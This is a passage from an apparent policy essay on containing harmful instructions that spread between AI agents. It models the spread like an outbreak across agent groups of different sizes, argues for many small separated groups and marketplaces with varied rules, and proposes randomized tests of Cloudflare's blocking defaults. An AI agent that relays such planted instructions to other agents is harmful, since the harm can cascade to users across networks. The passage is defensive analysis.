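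Real groups are only partly separated. Suppose each affected agent has a 0.5% chance of passing the instruction to a new group. An outbreak that affects 94 agents in a group of 100 then starts 94 × 0.005, or about 0.5, outbreaks elsewhere, and the harm dies out after reaching about two groups on average. In groups of 400, each outbreak starts about 1.9 others, so the harm can keep spreading from group to group. Separation is therefore a good reason to have many small groups but a poor reason to have a few huge ones, especially if all the agents in each run on the vendor's own model.

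The boundary also has to be in the right place. If Cloudflare's default blocks an agent from a review site, the agent can still exchange messages and files with every agent it dealt with before. The block protects the publisher's advertising but does little to stop a harmful instruction from spreading between agents.

Separation also lets groups try different rules. Each Fediverse server sets its own, and people who dislike them can, in theory, move to another server and take their contacts with them. Colglazier and colleagues point out that people on both sides of a block can still talk to everybody else, so a block between two servers need not split the network. Marketplaces for agents could work the same way. One might require a deposit from newcomers and another only signed requests, and after a year their members could compare losses from fraud. If every marketplace had the same rule,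 this comparison would be impossible, and a bad rule would do damage everywhere.

This works only if people can leave, and an agent that has learned its user's habits may be harder to leave than a Mastodon server. Somebody also has to compare the results properly. AWS and Cloudflare have tried different defaults, but on different sites with different visitors, so any difference in results could have many causes. Cloudflare could run a better test by randomly assigning each default to half of the new sites that carry advertising, and then publish the effects on their visits and income.
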